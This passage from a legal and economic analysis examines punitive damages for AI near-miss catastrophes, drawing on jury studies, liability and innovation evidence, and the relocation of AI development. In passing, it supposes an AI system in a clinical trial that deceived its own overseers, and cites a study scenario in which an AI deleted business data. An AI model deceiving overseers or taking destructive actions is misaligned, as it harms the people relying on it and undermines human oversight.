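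An AI developer that estimates the chance of catastrophe before a release creates evidence that a jury may later read. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, found that such evidence can count against a company. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered versions of a car accident case that differed in whether and how the company had analyzed the risk. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risks against costs. Even a sound analysis did not protect the company, and one that valued lives more highly, as government agencies do, received a larger penalty. Viscusi again attributes this to anchoring, with jurors starting from the company's own figure for the value of a life.

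Viscusi opens the article with a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The jury made the award partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design.

Robert MacCoun was not surprised by the experimental result. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a comment on Viscusi's article, he recalls how angry the public was to learn that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to its Pinto car.

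Recent technology cases give some support to Viscusi's finding. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) attributes the plaintiffs' success in two suits against Meta to the internal documents they obtained. In New Mexico, jurors saw employee warnings that Meta had disregarded. A California jury saw similar evidence of what the company knew and responded with punitive damages. However, ignoring a warning is worse than weighing a risk carefully, so these verdicts do not show that jurors would punish a company for analyzing a risk responsibly.

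If the bias carries over to AI, it would raise awards most for the developers that test most thoroughly. A company that recorded a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, valued each life at $10 million and released its system anyway could look callous to a jury even if the release was worth the risk, while a company that never ran the tests would have no such record to explain. This would discourage testing, which accurate awards should encourage.

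Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more likely beforehand after learning that it happened. Reid Hastie and Viscusi gave mock jurors and a sample of judges a hypothetical railroad accident. They argued that juries set punitive damages poorly, largely because jurors cannot set aside their knowledge of the outcome. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert disputed that the study justified changing the law. Hastie and Viscusi answered in their *Reply to Richard Lempert* that judging how a company managed a risk is difficult, and that a jury is unlikely to do it well. *Hindsight Bias & Tort Liability* (1999) advised lawmakers not to adopt one-sided reforms until researchers had studied how experiments differ from trials, and to test milder changes first, such as separate trials on liability and damages.

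Hindsight bias would probably make jurors quicker to call an AI developer reckless, but it could also lower the award. Suppose again that the correct award is $20 billion, which is $2 billion divided by the 10% chance of the near miss. Jurors who know that the patients fell ill may put that chance at 30%. Dividing by 30% gives an award of only $6.7 billion, and k falls to about 0.33. Jurors also know that the catastrophe did not happen, which could make it seem less likely than it was and lower the award further. The bias would raise the award only if the injuries made the catastrophe seem more likely, by enough to outweigh both effects.

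### What juries do in real trials

Punitive damages are rare in actual trials. The Bureau of Justice Statistics reported about 26,950 general civil trials in American state courts in 2005. Plaintiffs won almost 60% of them, and 5% of all winners, including many who never asked for punitive damages, received them. Wells, Eisenberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Decision to Award Punitive Damages*, found that the rate was nearly ten times higher in cases where plaintiffs had sought them. Past studies had put the overall rate at 3% to 5%, so between a quarter and a half of the plaintiffs who asked for punitive damages and won their cases would have received them.

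Punitive awards in real trials also look more predictable than the experiments suggest. Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues (1997), in *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, studied a year of jury trials in 45 of the most populous American counties and found a strong correlation between punitive and compensatory damages. The same pattern appeared in 25 years of awards from California and from Cook County, Illinois. The study found no evidence that punitive damages were more likely when an individual sued a business than when one individual sued another. Eisenberg and Heise (2011), in *Judge‐Jury Difference in Punitive Damages Awards*, confirmed the correlation in thousands of trials spanning more than a decade.

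The largest awards are an exception. Joni Hersch and Viscusi identified 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million and found that juries had made 95% of them. In *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* (2004), they report that these jury awards were highly unpredictable and not significantly correlated with compensatory damages. They also found, in 1996 data from state courts, that juries awarded punitive damages more often than judges and in larger amounts. In an earlier comparison, *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues found no substantial evidence of such a difference. The comparison is difficult because judges and juries hear different kinds of cases. A near-miss award for AI would nearly always exceed $100 million, the range where the evidence of predictability is weakest.

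The trial data and the experiments are consistent with each other. Compensatory awards range from thousands of dollars to many millions, so punitive awards can rise with them across thousands of cases even if two juries hearing the same case would choose very different amounts. Courts almost never learn what a second jury would have awarded, and pairs like the two BMW suits are unusual.

In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar accused Sunstein and his co-authors of "avoidance, error and overreaching". Mock jurors typically read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, and a judge may later reduce their award. Exxon supported the work of Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, and Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that the company had funded Viscusi while appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Because Exxon had a stake in the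 findings, evidence from actual trials is more valuable, though the funding does not make the experimental results wrong.

The case over that spill eventually reached the Supreme Court, which cut the award, by then $2.5 billion, to $500 million, partly out of concern that juries are unpredictable. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells replied in *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) that the Court had misread their data and that the evidence did not support this concern.

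For AI catastrophe risk, however, the predictability that Eisenberg and his co-authors found is bad news. Awards follow compensatory damages, and in a near miss compensatory damages say almost nothing about the size of the disaster that could have happened. Two recent verdicts against technology companies show how far the usual ratios are from what Weil's proposal needs:

- A federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, a multiplier of 4.7. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) notes that Tesla claims a pre-trial agreement limits the multiplier to 3.
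- In the California case against Meta and Google, the Cobb County Courier reports $3 million in compensatory damages and a recommended $3 million in punitive damages, a multiplier of 1.

Weil's clinical trial needs a multiplier of 200. If the jury used Tesla's multiplier of 4.7, it would award $47 million instead of $2 billion, and k would be about 0.02 even if the near miss had been certain to happen. With a multiplier of 1, k would be 0.005.

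### Blame when the defendant's product is an AI

Suspicion of AI could push awards up again. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 trial judges at judicial conferences. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either its human driver or its sensors. They also read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

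In one version, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. They assigned more fault to the taxi when it drove itself. The other 436 judges only set damages for pain and suffering, because the taxi company had already accepted full liability, and they awarded more for the same injuries when no human was driving. Training and experience evidently do not remove the bias, but the judges read a short written case, which is much simpler than a trial, and did not consider punitive damages.

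Studies of other kinds of dispute have found a similar penalty. A survey on trade secret cases by Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers Law School and her co-authors suggests that jurors may be more likely to find a defendant liable, and may award more, if it used AI to obtain the information. The University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025) reports that mock jurors considered an AI-made artwork more infringing than an identical one made by a human.

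Jurors who blame an AI system do not always make its company pay, though. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm, including a fake kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and had them divide the fault again among the other three.

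Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the attention checks, 36% put some blame on the AI system. In the data-loss story, one participant gave the system 65% of the fault and declined to blame the company separately. When participants had to reassign the system's share, they often moved some of it to the victim, the user or both instead of giving it all to the company. This happened in 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the system. Part of this was rescaling, in which everyone else's percentage rises in proportion once the AI system is removed. In 27% of the cases where the researchers could make the comparison, the victim or user received more than rescaling would explain.

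Such a shift would reduce the developer's share of compensation, and jurors who see the machine as the wrongdoer may also be less inclined to punish the people who built it. The clinical trial could prompt that reaction because the system deceived its own overseers. The experiment did not test this directly. Its participants did not set punitive awards or deliberate, and its companies had deployed the AI but had not necessarily developed it.

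Other evidence on whom people blame is mixed. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (2024) found that people assigned high blame to both the car company and the accident victim when a vehicle drove itself, but not when a human drove. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite an experiment in which people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared control and both made mistakes. Many AI systems work under human supervision, so their developers may benefit from the same tendency.

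In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment with 6,200 people in South Korea that is relevant to whether instructions could help jurors. Some participants watch a short video explaining that liability encourages companies to prevent accidents, and others watch one about court procedure. All then divide fault and set damages for traffic accidents involving human-driven and self-driving cars. Comparing the two groups tests whether explaining deterrence reduces any bias against self-driving cars or makes it worse.

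Even a strong dislike of AI would be unlikely to raise an award based on the injury alone to the right level. At Tesla's multiplier, the award in the clinical trial would have to rise more than 40 times to reach $2 billion, and more than 400 times if the near miss had only a 10% chance of happening. A jury that wasn't told to charge for the catastrophe would therefore probably award far too little, if it awarded punitive damages at all.

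A law that adopted Weil's proposal would change this by having jurors consider the possible catastrophe. They could then anchor on a number much larger than the value of the plaintiffs' injuries. If they based the award on the $1 trillion figure and ignored the 0.2% probability, they would award 500 times the expected harm.

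## Studies of high liability and innovation

If juries awarded 500 times the expected harm, developers might stop releasing useful systems as well as dangerous ones. Economists have studied what happened to research, products and safety in several other industries after liability suddenly rose or fell. None of their studies measures k, so a drop in new products after a wave of lawsuits could mean either that liability was too high or that it stopped products nobody should have sold.

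### Liability costs and research

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared what large American manufacturers paid for product liability insurance in the mid-1980s with how much research and development they did. Companies with higher liability costs innovated more when those costs were low to moderate, but the relationship reversed when they were very high. At the sample average, liability costs raised the intensity of research spending by 15%.

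Both halves of the result make sense. Liability gives a company a reason to research safer designs, but it also makes every new product more expensive to sell. The data compare companies, though, and insurers may charge an innovative company more because its products are untested. In that case research would be raising liability costs, not the other way round. Insurance costs also leave out much of what punitive damages would add, since standard policies often exclude them, as Viscusi noted in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*.

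Changes in state law give firmer evidence that liability can encourage research. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied caps on damages for pain, suffering and other non-economic harm. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced, repealed or changed such caps. While a cap was in force, inventors in the state filed about 14% fewer medical device patents, or roughly four fewer a year than the usual 28. Most of the drop came after five years.

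Medical device patents fell in states that capped malpractice damages. One explanation is that doctors who fear malpractice suits buy devices that lower the risk of a bad outcome, and a cap weakens that demand. The drop was much larger in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopedics, than in dentistry and optics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not change, so a general slump in the states with caps is an unlikely cause. The number of highly cited device patents did not fall significantly, which suggests that the caps prevented few major inventions.

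The study is a limited guide to punitive damages because caps on them had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on patents, and because liability fell on the doctors who used the devices rather than the companies that made them. The nearest AI equivalent would be a hospital that buys monitoring software because it fears a lawsuit over an AI system's mistakes.

### When suppliers withdraw

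Liability reduced the supply of materials for medical implants in the 1990s. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its products failed in many patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits after a maker of breast implants went bankrupt. Large chemical companies earned little from implants compared with what these suits could cost them, and many stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

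*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants that had prompted the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The decline began immediately and grew as more suppliers left the implant market.

American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. A loss of patient confidence in implants would have hurt foreign manufacturers too, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered over the following four to five years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost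 at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

They suggest that the same could happen in AI, where large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. Suppose a developer earns $30 million a year from biology startups that use its model, and their use adds $5 million of expected uninsurable harm. At k = 1, the developer expects to pay $5 million and keeps serving them. At k = 10, it expects to pay $50 million, so it cuts them off but still sells to everyone else. Its own research might not slow. DuPont's polymer patenting did not fall either, so a study of the suppliers alone would have missed the damage downstream.

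### Lawsuits against manufacturers

Suits against manufacturers have done less lasting harm. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants became about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but less. Applications in other categories held steady, patenting continued, and launches recovered soon after litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

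A troubled type of medical device could both attract lawsuits and discourage launches, which would make lawsuits appear to reduce launches more than they did. To check for this, Galasso and Luo used two features of federal regulation that affected how likely lawsuits were. For about 100 product categories, the FDA had kept some injury reports in an undisclosed database. A 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, then blocked many suits over devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. Both tests confirmed that litigation reduces launches.

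The sample contains only leading companies, and a startup with a single product might not survive a seven-year delay. Seven years would also cover many generations of AI models. Companies delay partly out of legal caution, because plaintiffs may present a new design as proof that the old one was defective. Retraining a system after a near miss could expose an AI developer to the same argument, so the developer might put off a fix that would make the public safer.

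### Childhood vaccines

Vaccines also protect people who never receive them, so a manufacturer's withdrawal harms people besides its customers. The Supreme Court described such withdrawals in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed nine suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales from the vaccine, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

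The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a program that pays people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. The act also restricted lawsuits and generally protects manufacturers that follow federal rules from punitive damages. A tax on each dose funds the program. The tax is now 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, regardless of how safe the vaccine is, so it gives manufacturers little reason to make vaccines safer.

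The best-known estimate of vaccine research after the 1986 act comes from the economist Amy Finkelstein. Galasso and Luo report in their study of damage caps that she linked three policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. Only one of these policies, the 1986 act, changed liability. The other two, a recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and Medicare's decision to pay for flu shots, increased demand. The estimate therefore can't show how much of the increase in trials came from protection against lawsuits. The evidence that liability drove manufacturers out of the market is stronger than the evidence that limiting it led to new research.

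### Small aircraft

Before 1994, accident victims could sue over any private plane a manufacturer had ever built. One suit against Cessna concerned a 47-year-old plane. Rodriguez reports in *Tort Reform & GARA* that the industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992, while annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986, and its chief executive said litigation was the only reason.

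Much of the cost had little to do with defective planes. Beech, another manufacturer, studied 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators blamed none of them on a design or manufacturing defect, but Beech still faced many suits, with claims averaging $10 million. It won most of the suits and spent an average of $530,000 defending each one. Legal fees like these can push k above 1 even when juries make no mistakes.

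The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most suits against a manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. Cessna opened a new factory in 1996, and by 2001 the industry was selling about 3,000 aircraft a year, three times as many as in 1994 but only a sixth as many as in 1978. Recessions, a shrinking number of pilots, a luxury tax and a glut of planes from the 1970s had also hurt sales, and the recovery coincided with an economic boom. Liability was probably a large cause of the decline, but Cessna's claim that it was the only cause is hard to believe.

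Liability for products already sold can keep a better one off the market. Unison Industries made magnetos, an ignition technology as old as powered flight. In the 1980s it developed an electronic replacement but shelved it, fearing that lawyers would use the improvement in lawsuits over magnetos already in service. It released the new system after the 1994 act and said it would not have invested without the act.

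The shortage of new planes may also have led to deaths. Nelson and Drews (2008) estimated in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability is responsible for these accidents only to the extent that it caused the fall in sales. Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall to liability, which leaves little of the decline for the other causes to explain.

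Pilots also behaved differently once they could no longer sue. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, analyzed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. A manufacturer can do little to change a plane as it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age must come mainly from owners and pilots. They estimated that the end of manufacturers' liability at that age cut the chance of an accident in a given year by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. Tabarrok reports 13.6% for the published version in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night.

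The underlying problem is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay for an accident. Several checks supported the estimate. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, they found no effect. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 showed a similar drop of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

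This finding is weak evidence about AI catastrophes. A pilot controls the plane and is the person most likely to die in it. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be bystanders with no control over the system, so a promise of compensation could hardly make them careless. The study also compares planes that had already been designed, so it can't show whether manufacturers put less care into new planes once they knew their liability would expire.

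### States without punitive damages

These studies mostly concern compensatory damages or liability in general. Viscusi studied punitive damages directly by comparing states. When he wrote, Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington did not allow them. If punitive damages made companies more careful, those four states should have been more dangerous than the rest.

| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Other states and DC |
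|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Factories reporting cuts in toxic discharges | 36% | 36% |
| Deaths from medical mishaps per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Product liability premiums per resident | $7.63 | $8.26 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Viscusi also ran regressions that adjusted for differences such as income and industry, and again found no sign of deterrence. He concluded that courts should stop awarding punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases.

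The Georgetown Law Journal published two replies. Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, listed thirteen errors and rejected the premise that punitive damages are worth having only if they deter, since they also exist to punish. Luban also raised the problem that national companies may be equally careful in every state. The second reply was Eisenberg (1998), *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages*.

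In *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (1998) answered that he had left out nationally marketed products such as cars for this reason. He added that companies do respond to other differences between states, and that workers' compensation laws have cut deaths on the job by a third. He conceded that no statistical test can prove an effect of zero. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, an economic primer, calls the comparison the best available but warns that the result may reflect the limits of the data.

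That warning seems right. Courts rarely award punitive damages, so the average company in the other 46 states expected to pay little more than one in Michigan. A comparison with only four states could easily miss the small improvement in safety that such a small difference might produce. The study also measured accidents, pollution and insurance, not research or new products, so it can't show whether punitive damages suppress innovation.

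Viscusi's explanation for the result matters more for AI than the result does. Eisenberg and his co-authors had found that punitive awards rise with compensatory ones, but a company doesn't know its compensatory damages when it chooses its precautions. Their statistical model explained only about 12% of the variation in whether winning plaintiffs received punitive damages, and a company couldn't use it to learn which of its decisions would lead to an award. Weil's formula would connect those decisions to the award by basing it on the danger the developer created, if juries could apply the formula.

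### Did innovative industries need protection from lawsuits?

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2025 that innovative technologies very often have limited liability. His examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media. His most important example is software, whose makers disclaim responsibility in contracts that users must accept. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* similarly credits much of the growth of the American internet to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Its cautionary examples are asbestos, small aircraft, tobacco and pesticides, which it says the country governed mainly through lawsuits.

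Ball starts from successes and looks back for a liability shield, so the list can't show that the shields caused the successes. There are other possible causes. The federal government agreed to buy COVID vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and software costs almost nothing to copy. R Street notes that the digital economy has doubled since 2020, but a law from 1996 can't by itself explain growth that recent.

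The list also leaves out innovative industries that had no such protection. Medical device companies kept patenting through years of mass litigation, and limits on doctors' liability reduced device patents. Companies have put driverless cars on the road without immunity from lawsuits.

Small aircraft are R Street's best example, and implants would have been another. In both industries, companies faced large costs for accidents they had not caused or could do little to prevent. Congress responded with narrow limits on liability. Aircraft makers remained liable for 18 years, and implant makers remained liable even though their suppliers no longer were. These laws support protecting companies from particular misdirected claims, a much weaker conclusion than R Street's. Its other cautionary examples are odd choices, since few people would count lower sales of asbestos or tobacco as a loss.

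Ball also thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. If he is right, very large awards might do little to discourage useful releases, but they would also do little for safety. He prefers to address catastrophes through technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power.

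### Evidence from AI products

Much of the argument about liability and AI products rests on predictions. The law professor Eugene Volokh predicts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that the threat of libel suits would lead AI companies to limit what their systems write about real people, including accurate information. He expects startups to suffer most, since they can't afford the lawyers and insurance that OpenAI can. In a February 2025 interview that Ball quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the legal system may be the biggest limit on how fast AI spreads, because nobody can deploy these systems unless a person takes responsibility for them. Nadella knows the market well, but he named no product that Microsoft had delayed.

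Character.AI is a more concrete case. After families sued it over harm to teenagers, including the suicide of a Florida boy, the company announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and legislators were also pressing it, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. It is also unclear whether the withdrawal was a loss. If the chatbots were as dangerous to teenagers as the families alleged, liability is meant to discourage companies from offering them to minors.

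These studies all concern ordinary liability, in which people sue over harm they have suffered. None measures how companies respond when a court charges them for harm that did not occur. The implant case probably applies best to such charges, because a supplier will leave any market where it expects to pay more than it earns, whatever the payment is for. The suppliers left quickly, after a few bankruptcies and before the courts had settled how much they owed. A first punitive award for a near miss could have the same effect on AI developers, even if later juries would have awarded far less.

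The findings that moderate liability encouraged research apply less easily to AI. Manufacturers had a reason to do more research because safer products would reduce their costs. An AI developer would have the same reason only if juries awarded less against safer systems. Otherwise, the developer's surest way to avoid an award would be to release less.

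## Evidence on whether liability moves development elsewhere

An American developer that fears a huge award could release its systems from another country. Its customers could switch to foreign models, or small companies with few assets could take over the riskiest work. In each case the danger would remain, but any harm might go uncompensated. Business leaders have made a similar complaint for decades. *The Economic Consequences of Expanded Corporate Liability* (Reuter, 1988) describes companies' concern that growing legal liabilities had made American firms less competitive internationally. No AI developer appears to have left a country to escape tort liability, so the evidence comes from legal rules, other industries and the market for Chinese models.

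### Moving the company

A developer can remain subject to American law after leaving the United States. In an injury case, courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened, or at least give that place heavy weight. If a company moves from San Francisco to Singapore but keeps selling to hospitals in Ohio, an injured patient there can still sue it under Ohio law. To avoid such suits, the company would have to give up its Ohio customers.

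Location matters more for punitive damages. Because these awards exist to punish and deter, some American courts decide which law applies by looking first at where the misconduct occurred and where the company has its headquarters. A federal appeals court did this after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, and used the law of the crash site only to break ties. A developer that trains and tests its models in a country without punitive damages could therefore argue that it owes none. A state could block that argument with a statute that covers every injury within its borders, wherever the developer made its decisions.

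A foreign company may also be outside a court's jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear a worker's suit against the British maker of the machine that injured him. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. This defense would be hard to use for an AI company that sells subscriptions directly to people in a state, but it might work for one that only posts a model online for anyone to download.

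A valid judgment is worth little if plaintiffs can't reach the developer's assets. Suppose again that a near miss has a 10% chance of happening and the accurate award is $20 billion, but the developer has moved everything abroad except $1 billion in American accounts and data centers. Plaintiffs can collect only that $1 billion, so the developer's expected payment is $100 million for $2 billion of expected harm, and k is 0.05.

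The plaintiffs could ask a foreign court to enforce the rest, but many courts that would enforce an American award of compensation won't enforce punitive damages. Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of a California judgment in 1992, and the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments permits such refusals. Punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened would be among the hardest awards to collect abroad.

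Weil concedes that tort law alone doesn't solve regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules suit them. He suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but he doubts it is feasible. The treaty would also have to cover punitive damages explicitly to help with uninsurable risk.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would address part of the problem by requiring foreign developers to name a U.S. agent to receive legal papers before making an AI system available in the country. The attorney general would keep a public registry of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that deployed a system without one. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists referral to the Judiciary Committee as the bill's last action. A 2026 draft from Senator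 Blackburn's office includes similar provisions.

An agent makes a foreign developer easier to sue, but the bill doesn't require the developer to keep assets or insurance in the country. The bill forbids a developer without an agent to "deploy" a system, but that ban may not cover models that people download. The bill defines a deployer as someone who uses or operates a system, and a foreign developer can publish a model without operating it for anyone.

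A similar argument concerns differences among American states. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that dozens of separate state laws would burden small companies most and could cause the country to lose its lead in AI. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary from state to state, so developers have the same basic incentive everywhere. This is less true of punitive damages, which a few states do not allow. If courts follow the approach taken in the Chicago crash case, a developer could gain by moving its headquarters to one of those states.

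### Evidence from polluting industries

The closest large body of evidence concerns pollution havens, places that attract dirty industries because their environmental rules are weak. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the change in net imports they attributed to these costs equaled 10% of the total growth in trade.

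Hanna found in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) that Clean Air Act amendments led the American multinationals they covered to shift production abroad modestly, increasing their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The heavily regulated companies did not expand disproportionately in developing countries, where one would expect the weakest rules.

These estimates probably exaggerate how many AI developers would relocate. Pollution rules apply where the factory stands, so a company can escape them by moving the factory and still sell to the same customers. Tort liability usually applies where a product injures someone, wherever it was made. The estimates may understate how many customers would switch suppliers, because sending a model across a border costs almost nothing, unlike shipping steel. None of the studies covers anything like a $20 billion award, which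 could threaten a company's survival.

Simple comparisons of places can also mislead. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, describe an earlier study by Levinson of state taxes on hazardous waste. States with high taxes seemed to attract more waste, because states that already received a lot of it had raised their taxes to discourage more. After correcting for this, Levinson found that higher taxes reduced shipments. A comparison of AI liability laws could go wrong in the same way if states with many developers were the first to pass them.

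### Europe's retreat from one liability law

Fear of losing AI companies has influenced European policy, though there is little evidence that liability drives them away. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

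Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the withdrawal was part of an effort to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, and denied that American pressure was the reason. Axel Voss, who was leading work on the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that it would leave companies with legal uncertainty and favor the largest ones. Both arguments were about competitiveness. A company selling across the European Union might prefer one moderately strict rule to 27 national ones.

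AI companies still face liability in the European Union despite the withdrawal. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against its importer or authorized representative in the EU. A developer therefore gains little by moving abroad if it continues to sell to Europeans.

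Apple and Meta both held back AI products from Europe in 2024, but they blamed competition law and uncertainty over regulation, including privacy rules, not product liability. If developers withhold products after December and cite the new directive, that would be better evidence that liability drives them away. It would still be weak evidence of the effect of a high k, because the directive provides compensation for actual harm but no punitive damages.

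### Customers switching to Chinese models

American companies are already adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In a joint report published in November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and attributed the adoption to low prices, easy customization and performance close to that of leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

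The price differences are large. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output, about 750,000 words, cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable model, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models. Airbnb said it used Alibaba's Qwen because it is "fast and cheap", a remark the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted in a letter to the company.

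Buyers also have other motives for choosing open-weight models. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), a software executive said that these models respond faster and avoid the risk that an AI laboratory will launch a competing product. Kulp also found that they were still far from the norm in large companies.

None of these buyers mentioned liability, which is unsurprising because no American law yet charges developers for uninsurable risk, so such a charge can't have caused the switching. Existing legal risks may even favor American suppliers. Several of them promise to cover paying customers against certain copyright claims, whereas a company that downloads free weights usually has to bear those costs alone. The switching does show that many customers have a cheap alternative and will use it.

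Liability could widen the price gap between American and Chinese models. If an accurate charge for uninsurable risk were $5 per million Fable tokens and Anthropic passed all of it on, the price would rise from $50 to $55. A customer willing to pay $60 more for Fable than for DeepSeek would stay at that price but leave at k = 10, when the charge would be $50 and the price $100. Cheaper American models would be more vulnerable, because a $5 charge would more than double the price of a model sold at $4.40 to compete with Z.ai's.

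The AI LEAD Act would reduce this advantage. If a developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, a customer that deployed its model could owe whatever the developer would have owed. An American company that ran a free Chinese model would then have to consider the model's danger as well as its price. The company could seek reimbursement from the developer but, like the victims, might be unable to collect.

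The bill also treats a deployer as a developer if it substantially modifies a system in a way the original developer had not authorized or reasonably anticipated. Developers publish open weights partly so that others can adapt them, so ordinary customization might not count, and the rule on unreachable developers would then matter more. The bill lists "damages" among the remedies but does not specify whether these include punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen.

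### Less careful or merely cheaper

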